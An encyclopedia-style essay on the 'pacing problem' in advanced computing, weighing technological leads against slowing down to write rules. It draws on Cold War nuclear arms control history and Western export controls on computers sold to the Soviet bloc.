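# The Pacing Problem: Keeping a Lead in Advanced Computing While Slowing Down to Write the Rules

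## What the pacing problem is

The pacing problem is the difficulty of keeping a lead in a technology while slowing innovation enough to write effective rules for it. Legal scholars also use the term more loosely for the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. Both meanings apply to advanced computing, which covers the most advanced hardware and software. The field chiefly consists of artificial intelligence (AI), supercomputers and quantum computers, which use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations. Governments want to lead in these fields for military and economic reasons, and moving quickly helps them do so. But good rules take time because officials must learn what a machine does, agree on definitions and find a test that inspectors can apply.

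In the 2023 Arms Control Today article *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies*, Lindsay Rand, then a doctoral candidate working on nuclear policy, predicted that Washington would face a "pacing issue". It would compete to lead in advanced computing, but it would also have to slow innovation enough to set better guidelines for the technology's legitimate use, for access to it, and for research and development.

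Rand's argument starts from documents of President Joe Biden's administration. On 4 May 2022 Biden signed two directives on quantum technology. An executive order strengthened the committee advising on the national quantum programme and declared American leadership important. A memorandum addressed the danger that quantum computers pose to encryption and included plans for stronger cryptographic standards. Rand thought the two directives sent mixed signals, since the government admitted a danger while endorsing a race. In October the White House added a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force and did not specify when AI called for caution. She concluded that the administration would put rapid innovation first and keep regulation light.

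The administration also had not explained what it meant by leadership or what it would do with it. Rand thought this mattered because governments cannot inspect a rival's software to see how good it is. They have to rely on statements and impressions, so an undefined promise to lead can look like readiness for an arms race. Finally, she argued that light regulation leaves a government with recommendations and measures it takes after a risk has appeared, so it deals with problems it might have prevented. She pointed to nuclear weapons, where a reactive approach led to decades of slow reductions that then stalled.

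Rand's evidence comes from her reading of policy papers, and one of them fits her argument badly. The government began work on new cryptographic standards as a preventive measure, before any quantum computer could break the old ones. She also doubted that rules had to slow progress much, and thought standards for military systems, such as testing before deployment, would act as guardrails without fundamentally impeding innovation. If she is right, the dilemma is milder for that class of rules than she suggests.

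### A lag and a choice of speed

In its descriptive sense, the pacing problem is the claim that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally," as the writer Larry Downes put it in 2009. He called this the "law of disruption." In a 2018 essay for The Bridge, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer quotes Downes and gives three causes. Innovators combine cheap components, such as chips, sensors and code, that keep improving. The public quickly gets used to new tools and resists losing them. American government has grown worse at adapting as new rules pile up on old ones. One of Thierer's examples is the antitrust case against Microsoft. In 2001, an appeals court remarked that it was judging conduct six years old, and that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

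In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote that the lag leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules at all. One rule that became obsolete was the US Congress's 1958 ban on any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress assumed that such substances were rare, but scientists soon found that a large share of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Congress did not loosen the ban until 1996.

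Writers on AI have broadened the descriptive sense. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) defines the problem as governance, which moves at the speed of politics and bureaucracies, lagging behind innovation in industry laboratories. Participants whose views appear in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, named two further lags. Research on making AI safe trails research on making it capable, and technical standards arrive late, with one international standard for managing AI risk taking four to five years. These lags call for different remedies, since a legislature can pass a law in a week if it must but cannot order a laboratory to discover a reliable safety test.

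In the other sense of the term, which Rand's article uses, pacing means deliberately advancing a technology more slowly than is possible, without stopping, so that safeguards and rules can catch up. The 2026 calls to slow AI development raise the problem in this sense. Either slowing the technology or speeding up the law can narrow the gap between them. Legal scholars have mostly tried to speed up the law, because they think nobody will succeed in slowing a technology with great economic or military value.

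Evidence that law lags behind technology does not by itself justify pacing. Marchant described legislation as often gridlocked and regulation as ossified, and a deadlocked legislature may waste any extra time it gets. Some scholars would also leave the gap open. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article by a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, because forecasts are unreliable and early statutes invite biased enforcement and capture by the industries they regulate. On that view, extra time to legislate early is of little use, or even harmful.

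### The Collingridge dilemma

Delay helps rule-makers only if they learn something during it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that while a technology is young and easy to control, society tends to know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he argued, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

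The motor car went through both stages. In July 1908 the House of Lords debated the harm done by dust from motor traffic. According to Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, one peer described the plight of roadside cottagers on Sunday afternoons and cited a Royal Commission that saw three possible remedies: alter the cars, treat the roads or regulate speed. The chemistry behind smog from exhaust fumes was discovered only in the 1950s, in Los Angeles, when cars were already in use on a large scale. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts smog among the harms whose mechanism scientists identified late. It explains that regulation after such discoveries is slow and contentious because the new finding is uncertain at first and threatens established activities, so honest scientific doubt mixes with advocacy by people who have something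 to lose.

Regulators did eventually cut the pollution, and the same article treats the dilemma as a hindrance that they can often overcome. They have done well where a new machine causes harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, and in fields such as civil aviation, where a small number of expert organisations can build precaution into everything they do. They have done worse with new mechanisms of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with technologies that have no clear boundary, among which the article includes AI. The article adds that regulators can catch up later only if the damage done in the meantime is not irreversible.

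The dilemma is distinct from the legal lag, although writers often confuse the two. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on AI policy, treats the lag as compounding the dilemma. Even a parliament that could pass a statute overnight would still have to know what to put in it. Part of that knowledge comes from use, since many effects of a technology show only after people have bought it and adapted their lives to it. Slowing deployment may therefore slow a state's own learning, but the state can avoid some of that loss if it slows the development of new models while people go on using and studying the existing ones.

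In a second essay, written for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to most regulation of technology, Thierer reads the dilemma as an implicit argument for controlling inventions before they spread. Collingridge's own advice was broader. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decisions that society could reverse cheaply, which meant keeping several technical options open, preferring small units to giant plants, and avoiding large sunk costs. He also held that competition between firms or states makes correction harder, because rivals concentrate on perfecting one approach and stop questioning it. That is an argument for caution about races in particular, even where the rules are good.

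### Whether the lag is inevitable

Some scholars reject the idea that law trails technology. In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Meg Leta Jones (2017) calls the pacing problem a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops outside society, by its own logic, and then causes society to change. She tested a version of this belief against the history of the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones. If a technology's own features drove the law, she reasoned, it should strain legal systems in the same way wherever it arrived, and lawmakers should respond in the same sequence. She found that the effects and responses varied between places and periods and depended a good deal on politics. In a later essay, *Constructing AI Speech*, Kaminski and Jones argue that law likewise shapes AI according to what a society values.

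A stronger version of the objection holds that technology cannot outrun society. Technology Liberation Front's *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) relies on the economist Robin Hanson's claim that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast people adopt new technologies. This is plausible for smartphones but weaker for dangers that do not depend on wide adoption, such as a weapon fielded by one army or a system that nobody outside one laboratory has seen.

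Thierer settles on what historians call soft determinism, in which technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. That position fits the evidence better than either extreme. Jones's comparison is evidence against the claim that the law must always follow technology along one path, but slow courts and outdated statutes still exist. Her objection makes pacing look more feasible, since people who set the speed of a technology can choose a different speed. Belief in determinism also matters, because a government convinced that nobody can slow a race has no reason to try. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences, whether or not technology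 drives history.

### Use, access and research

The three kinds of rules in Rand's statement, on research, access and use, affect a lead in different ways. A rule on research limits what scientists and companies may develop, for instance through a moratorium on one kind of experiment. It threatens the lead directly because it binds the leader's own laboratories, and it applies at the stage when officials know least. A rule on access limits who may have the technology, usually through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or sending goods, software or knowledge abroad. In the 1970s, for example, the United States and Britain partly disagreed over limits on computer sales to the Eastern Bloc. Export controls are meant to slow the follower and may lengthen a lead, though exporters lose sales. A rule on use limits what the holders of a technology may do with it, and can leave research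 untouched. But it comes late, when many people may already depend on what it forbids.

Much of advanced computing is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Rand's example is the drone swarm, a fleet of networked drones that fly in coordination. Armed forces want swarms to overwhelm an enemy's defences, while farmers and emergency services have peaceful uses for them. Rules on the underlying technology therefore affect far more than arms manufacturers, and companies with no military business have reason to oppose them.

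Hardware is easier to govern than software because inspectors can test a physical component and negotiators can define it in an agreement. Rand notes that software innovations leave no object to track or verify. AI involves both hardware and software. Developers use large amounts of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) to build a frontier model, which is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Officials can count chips and visit data centres, but the finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy without removing the originals.

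Governments can thus control software indirectly, by controlling the hardware it needs. This works as long as a given capability requires a given amount of hardware, but better software reduces that amount by getting more out of the same chips. Performance thresholds, such as a number of operations per second above which a rule applies, go out of date for the same reason. Rand expected advances in one branch of computing to set off a chain of advances in others. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same. If that process compounds, a small head start could grow into a large one, and a month's delay might shorten the leader's lead by more than a month.

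### What a lead is

Leadership could mean having the best model, the most compute, the largest market share or the strongest armed forces, and a country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. For weighing delay, the useful measure of a lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months.

In the simplest case, suppose that leader and follower advance at the same rate and the leader is *L* months ahead. If the leader drops to a fraction *s* of its former speed for *T* months while the follower keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to *L* − (1 − *s*)*T*. A leader eight months ahead that works at half speed for six months keeps five months of its lead. This formula assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. In practice, the follower may learn by copying the leader, in which case a slower leader gives it less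 to copy, or it may speed up because it sees a chance to catch up.

Whether a state should slow down then depends on its values and on two questions of fact. The first is how much of its lead the state would lose from a given delay, once rivals have reacted. The second is how much better its rules would be than those it would have written without the delay.

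## Nuclear weapons: how the race and the treaties were timed

During the Cold War, the United States led the Soviet Union in one nuclear technology after another, and some of the president's advisers wanted to trade the lead for an agreement before it lost its value. Each time, the president had to guess how soon the Soviet Union would catch up and whether it would keep an agreement. Archives in both countries have since opened enough that many of those guesses can be checked.

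### The atomic monopoly and the hydrogen bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only nuclear power, with about nine bombs (Norris, Arkin and Cochran, *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*). On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks before negotiating controls. The Americans feared giving up their monopoly in exchange for a promise. Stalin had reason to fear letting inspectors into his country while only the Americans knew how to build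 the weapon. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because it needed Soviet consent.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had expected the monopoly to last up to twenty years. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, and there is little sign that a more generous American offer would have stopped it, so it is doubtful that the Americans missed a chance for a treaty.

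The Soviet test started an argument in Washington about a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, which releases energy by fusing light atoms and has no natural limit on its power. The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed the programme in October 1949. Six members wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a violator's test. The committee also judged that America's atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack. President Truman's military advisers feared that only the Soviet Union would have the larger weapon, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

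The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb the next August and a full two-stage weapon in November 1955, so the American lead was about three years. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet effort and still responded in time. The US strategic stockpile was growing fast, from about 200 weapons in 1949 to nearly 900 in 1953 by the count of Norris and colleagues. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb from 1948, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since waiting may have carried little risk for the United States even if it would not have led Stalin to hold back.

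### The test moratorium and the test ban

The nuclear powers tried a pause in testing in 1958. The United States and Britain stopped when talks on ending nuclear tests opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later, after two final explosions. The three countries had no treaty and no inspectors. American weapons designers feared losing staff and leaving designs unproven, and officials worried about secret underground tests.

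The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. In about two months it set off more than fifty explosions, including the largest in history. It must have prepared the series while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962. The informal pause had therefore favoured the Soviet Union, which had kept itself ready to resume testing.

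In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Mahnken (2020), in *Forging the Tools of 21st Century Great Power Competition*, describes limits on testing as meant both to reduce environmental damage and to slow the development of weapons. The treaty did far more to reduce the damage. Negotiators could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes (the Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three), so the treaty still allowed underground testing. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. But neither has tested in the atmosphere since, and each could check the other's compliance with that ban from outside its territory.

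### Multiple-warhead missiles

The clearest test of whether to use a lead or trade it was the multiple-warhead missile, or MIRV, which releases several warheads at separate targets. It threatened strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first in a crisis or to rush into an arms build-up. Planners assumed that destroying one missile in its silo took two warheads. An attacker with single-warhead missiles would therefore use two missiles to destroy one, disarming itself faster than its enemy. With eight warheads on each missile, one missile could destroy four, which gave an attacker an advantage in striking first.

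President Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Days later Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which ended Johnson's plan to open arms talks that autumn. Richard Nixon inherited the lead and had to decide what to do with it.

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructs the decision from American archives. A ban on missiles with several warheads was practical only for a short time. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, so a ban on testing could be verified without inspectors on Soviet soil. Once a country had finished testing, outsiders could not tell a missile with several warheads from a missile with one without inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests and scheduled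 21 more for the following year. The new administration took until November to settle a position and begin exploratory talks.

By May, Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had a plan ready called "Stop Where We Are", under which both countries would freeze their missile launchers and give up multiple warheads and missile defences. His agency warned that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its heavy missiles, and an official calculated that 400 such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon it would limit his freedom to act.

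They had serious reasons for wanting the weapon. In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon notes that Soviet factories were building 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the negotiations. He quotes Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, arguing that multiple warheads were the only feasible response because many members of Congress opposed more military spending.

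Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. In April 1970 the American delegation instead offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, with on-site inspections. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each proposal suited the side that made it, since the Americans had nearly finished their tests and the Soviets still had theirs to do. According to Kieninger, the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and to fail in the talks. Smith wrote in his memoir, quoted in a Stimson Center article, that a cynic might suspect the two sides of cooperating to keep the weapon.

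The first American multiple-warhead missiles went on alert on 19 August 1970, each with up to three warheads, and a submarine version followed in 1971. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT I agreement, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) argued in the agreement's favour that it interrupted Soviet programmes and left American ones alone. The Soviet Union began testing multiple warheads in the summer of 1973 and deployed them in 1974.

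The figures below add up the land-based and submarine missile warheads in the yearly tables of Norris and colleagues, leaving out bombers.

| End of year | American missile warheads | of which on land | Soviet missile warheads | of which on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,900 | 1,244 | 1,648 | 1,361 |
| 1975 | 6,112 | 2,144 | 2,649 | 1,917 |
| 1980 | 7,040 | 2,144 | 6,912 | 5,002 |

The American margin was widest in the mid-1970s. By 1980 it had almost disappeared, and each side had about four times as many missile warheads as in 1970. On land the Soviet Union was far ahead because its larger missiles could carry more. The Soviet figures are less certain. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, credited each Soviet missile with the most warheads it could carry or with the number in the treaty rules, and they note that some missiles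 probably carried fewer. Soviet archives nevertheless confirm the trend. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found more than 3,000 warheads on almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles by 1978–79, very close to the warning Nixon's officials had circulated in 1969.

Once the Soviet programme was moving, the United States could no longer get the earlier bargain. In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to stop testing multiple warheads on land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that it embarrassed him. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 multiple-warhead launchers each, which left ample room for growth. Kissinger then told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. Krepon doubts that he was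 being candid, since everyone involved had known what would follow.

No one knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban on multiple warheads in 1969, because it was never offered one. It had rejected an American freeze in 1964, when it was behind, and its negotiators did not raise multiple warheads in the first talks. But it wanted limits on missile defences, which would have removed one of the main reasons for multiple warheads. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, later judged that the refusal to seek a ban had harmed American security, but he doubted that Nixon could have pushed one through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets. The case is therefore strong evidence that using the lead brought only a temporary advantage, and weaker evidence that the lead could have secured a treaty.

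The same negotiators limited missile defences in 1972, before either country had built many. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Yet the United States gave up little. The Senate had saved Nixon's defence system by a single vote in 1969, and according to the 1972 briefing notes, Congress would not have paid for all of it. The treaty also failed to stop the deployment of missiles with multiple warheads, which missile defences had helped to justify. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that the United States would not deploy multiple warheads if there were no Soviet missile defences. Deployment continued even though the treaty had already capped those defences.

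### Misjudging the rival

Presidents who chose speed were relying on estimates of Soviet progress, which were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Groves had expected the Soviets to be much slower than they were. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American officials and politicians overestimated Soviet progress because the launch looked like proof of a lead in missiles. *Tech-Politik*, a CSIS review of Cold War technology policy, points out that American military missile programmes were more advanced than anything Sputnik demonstrated.

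In February 1960 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. Norris and colleagues count 10 Soviet missiles at the end of that year, and 57 American ones. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the supposed "missile gap". Satellite photographs disproved it during his first year in office, but the American force still grew to 854 missiles by the end of 1965, when the Soviet Union had 225. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,361, more than the United States. The Americans had hurried to catch up with a country that was behind them, though the mistaken estimate was not the only cause of either build-up.

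Political pressure could also distort an estimate. In 1969 Nixon and Kissinger wanted Congress to fund missile defences, and a Soviet multiple-warhead threat would have helped their case. Time reports that Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, spent most of the year telling them that the Soviets had not tested such weapons, until the White House pushed him to weaken his agency's estimates.

The Soviet Union had the weapons by the late 1970s, but American analysts overestimated their accuracy. They believed that half the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of the target. Soviet test records examined by Podvig show a distance of 350 to 400 metres, a large difference when the target is a hardened silo. Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the ability to destroy American silos that US intelligence had credited it with ten years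 earlier. Nixon's choice thus damaged American security less than its critics feared, but the fear was still expensive because it helped to justify a new generation of American missiles and a missile defence programme.

### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and limited American research on them to defence. He had refused to propose a ban on multiple warheads that same year. His advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable on a battlefield and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also saw that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mostly help weaker countries. The military had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

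The renunciation helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not set up a system of inspection. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

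The United States had stopped, and its rival had secretly used the time to pull ahead, the outcome opponents of restraint fear most. The harm to American security was limited because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and a leader with another weapon to fall back on is less exposed when a rival cheats. The treaty also gave other countries a legal standard, and most appear to have kept to it.

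### Missed restraint or useful strength

One reading of this history is that the superpowers repeatedly passed up restraint when it was easier, and later gave up more to achieve less. Rand's warning against a reactive policy fits this reading. Two Russian specialists, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, similarly argue in a Stimson Center collection on multiple warheads that an early limit would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous. The later treaties partly support this view. In January 1993, 24 years after Smith proposed a ban on multiple warheads, the United States and Russia signed an agreement to remove them from land-based missiles, but the agreement never came into force.

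The rival reading is that strength made agreement possible. In the same collection, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that successive administrations believed restraint would weaken deterrence and unsettle America's allies. The best example of strength leading to agreement is from the 1980s. The Soviet Union had placed new medium-range missiles in Europe, and President Reagan began deploying American ones in 1983. Mahnken explains that Reagan hoped to eventually eliminate the whole class through negotiation. The Soviets walked out of the talks, but in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating such missiles on both sides.

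Gorbachev came to power between the deployment and the treaty, so we cannot separate the effect of American pressure from that of a new Soviet leader. Strength also did not always reassure or impress the other side. In interviews published by the National Security Archive, nearly all the former Soviet officials questioned recalled believing that the United States was preparing a first strike. The history of multiple warheads also fits the theory badly. Some officials had defended them as a bargaining chip, but Krepon finds that neither side traded such chips away until Reagan and Gorbachev did, some fifteen years after SALT I. The 1987 treaty seems to have depended on both governments having weapons they wanted to give up. In 1969 only the Americans had multiple warheads, and they wanted to keep them.

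### What carries over to computing

A handful of decisions, nearly all involving the same two states, cannot show how often restraint works. Historians also choose these cases knowing how they ended, and tend to remember the dramatic ones. None of the decisions led to nuclear war, but a policy that carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could easily have left the same record as a safe one. The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. The atmospheric test ban shows that rivals do not always exploit restraint, the Soviet germ programme shows that signing a treaty does not guarantee compliance, and the history of multiple warheads shows that using a lead is not always enough to keep it.

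The contest in advanced computing also has different participants. During the Cold War, the American government paid for much of the important research and was often the first customer for the results. According to CSIS, private industry has since taken over that role. A president could halt nuclear tests by ordering government laboratories to stop. To slow a technology that companies develop and sell, a government has to pass a law, bargain with the companies or persuade them. Companies that slow down risk losing revenue to one another as well as to foreign competitors.

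Limits on advanced computing are also harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Mahnken concludes that AI, quantum computing and cyber weapons are unsuited to arms control because they are dual use and already widespread. Nuclear negotiators could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so Smith wanted to stop the flight tests, which could be observed. Software leaves even less to inspect, so a rule on it would also need to cover a step that others can observe.

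Nuclear powers could also reach a point where they had enough weapons. A country that could destroy any attacker with the weapons that survived a first strike gained little from building more, so it could slow down at modest risk even if its rival did not. Nobody has yet established whether a lead in AI can reach such a point.

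## Computer exports to the Soviet bloc: rules on access

A state can also protect its lead by slowing its rival. If a ban on sales sets the follower back six months, the leader can spend six extra months on testing and rule-writing and still be as far ahead as before. Western governments restricted sales of computers to communist countries from 1958 until the end of the Cold War. The record gives some idea of how much delay such a policy can cause and what drawbacks it has.

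### How CoCom worked

The allies agreed on their export limits through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. They set it up in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet atomic test, and by 1953 it had fifteen members, including Britain, France, West Germany and Japan. The fullest account from the period is *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. According to the study's chapter on CoCom, *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the members signed no treaty and probably never wrote their agreement down.

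The committee kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with possible military uses, including computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial goods without permission, to sell others only in fixed quantities, and to report on how buyers used the rest. The number of items under embargo rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. Members reviewed the lists every few years, mostly to update the technical descriptions.

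A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could ask the other members for an exception at a weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to agree, and usually they all did. In 1977 they refused only 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered. The United States objected in 30 of those cases, yet it also submitted the most requests, because American firms led the world in computers and computers made up more than half the value of approved exceptions. The low refusal rate probably understates what the committee prevented, since a government had little reason to submit a request that was sure to fail.

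CoCom could not punish anyone, and each member enforced the rules under its own laws. A government that insisted on a sale could declare it a matter of national interest, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years. American executives accused French, German and Japanese firms of evading the rules, mostly on anecdotal evidence. The allies in turn resented American law for requiring a licence from Washington to resell American goods that had already left the United States. They also complained about delays, as members had 18 days to answer a request and the United States missed the deadline more often than any other member.

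### Britain and the slower computers

*Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British government files, describes an understanding that British and American officials reached in the late 1960s. Britain could export all but the most powerful computers, though not the know-how to make them, and the United States would not withhold the American components that British machines needed. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, the historian Frank Cain thinks Washington allowed the sale of slower British machines to keep Britain in CoCom.

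Britain and the United States soon disagreed about which computers could be sold to the Soviet bloc. In 1968 Britain had merged nearly all its computer makers into one company, International Computers Limited (ICL), and ministers wanted it to export. The next year its chairman, John Wall, visited Moscow and came back hoping for orders of £50 million to £100 million over five years. He also thought he could persuade the Soviets to base their standard computers on ICL's design rather than IBM's. Prime Minister Harold Wilson wanted to press Washington for export licences without revealing how much business was at stake, in case IBM heard about it.

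In 1970 the United States vetoed the sale of two ICL computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, the site of the world's largest proton accelerator. American officials feared that Soviet scientists would use them for nuclear weapons calculations. The new British prime minister, Edward Heath, appealed to President Nixon, reminding him of his promise to look favourably on the sale because it meant much more to Britain's smaller economy. The State Department supported the sale and the Defense Department opposed it. Nixon approved it in May 1971 on condition that Britain accept safeguards against military use and support tight controls on computers at the next review of the CoCom lists.

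British officials wanted shorter lists, but most did not want to abolish CoCom. They feared a free-for-all in which other countries would be less scrupulous than Britain. Manufacturers complained that officials revised the lists so slowly that integrated circuits would be commonplace by the time the rules on them were updated. They also suspected American companies of keeping goods on the lists until they were ready to sell them in Eastern Europe themselves. This suspicion was hard to disprove because governments used the same security arguments to defend commercial and military interests.

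### Inspectors in Soviet computer rooms

The safeguards for Serpukhov became the model for later sales. The historian Mario Daniels describes them in an article that builds on his earlier study of the years 1968 to 1974 and is reprinted in *Einblicke / Insights* (Bellotti, Daniels and Shin, 2024). In March 1974 Henry Kissinger signed a secret memorandum that raised the speed threshold for special scrutiny of computers from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. In exchange, buyers of large machines had to accept safeguards after the sale.

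Western engineers had free access to the exported computers, visited the largest ones every month, and in some cases lived at the site for years. The seller or buyer handed over records of the machines' calculations, which American intelligence analysts examined. Sellers sometimes had to reduce a computer's power to fit its stated purpose. They also limited the buyer's stock of spare parts, so that the machine would eventually break down if the West cut off supplies.

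The Soviet Union accepted these terms from 1971, although it refused international nuclear inspectors until 1986 and had resisted all but a few inspections in the test-ban talks. It made an exception for the computers because it badly wanted them and could not build equivalents. A leader with something to sell may therefore get inspections that it could not get by offering only restraint.

The sellers paid for the safeguards. ICL spent £60,000 to £80,000 a year on those at Serpukhov, and a British delegate to CoCom calculated that ten years of quarterly inspections would cost more than the profit on a machine. American officials thought their allies were exaggerating. They later approved an IBM computer for the Kama truck factory and two Sperry Univac machines for the airline Aeroflot. Intourist, the state travel agency, wanted two large IBM machines but had to settle for a smaller one after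 the United States refused.

The arrangement broke down over a weather-forecasting computer. In August 1975 the American firm Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76 to the Hydrometeorological Center in Moscow, one of three world centres for processing weather data. The Cyber 76 was more than sixteen times as powerful as the computer at Kama, and the American military used the same model to design nuclear weapons. Control Data offered to station two employees in Moscow, give them the only copy of the operating software, and monitor the machine live from the United States.

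A panel of 26 government experts decided that no safeguard would work. They argued that Soviet operators could repeatedly take a tenth of a second of computing time without detection, and that these runs would add up to something of military importance. By contrast, a 1971 panel had thought that secretly using less than about a quarter of a computer's capacity, for two years or more, would not be worth the trouble to the Soviets.

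Control Data replied that ten hours a month would mean 360,000 runs of a tenth of a second, or 12,000 a day, which inspectors would easily notice. It added that nuclear work for the US government took 450 hours on such a machine, so at ten hours a month the job would last nearly four years. The Commerce Department still refused the licence in June 1977. The company stood to lose a sale, but its figures suggest that no safeguard could meet the panel's standard. Nobody had reported a Soviet violation, and Daniels links the stricter standard to worsening relations between the superpowers.

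But the clean record is weak evidence of good behaviour. In 1976 a Defense Department panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, noted that the companies policed their own customers and had little reason to report them. It also doubted that safeguards could reliably keep the computers out of military use. Bucy's main objection was that safeguards did not control the knowledge passed on with the sale of a large computer. Soviet staff who ran large computers would gain skills that might help them design their own, and those skills could not be taken back. His panel called the lead time from a major advance "extremely perishable" and wanted controls to focus on design and manufacturing know-how. The Defense Department adopted its recommendations in 1977, and in the 1980s officials tried to keep Soviet visitors away from supercomputers on American campuses.

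### Why the Soviet Union fell behind

The Soviet Union was far behind in computing before, during and after this relaxation. The CIA estimated that the country built 800 computers in 1970, when American companies built 16,000, and American analysts thought its designs were at least a generation old. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. At the end of the decade the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy it, and their version, Ryad, began to appear in about 1972, after IBM had introduced its next series. This puts the gap at roughly eight years for ordinary large computers. It may have been longer for the fastest machines.

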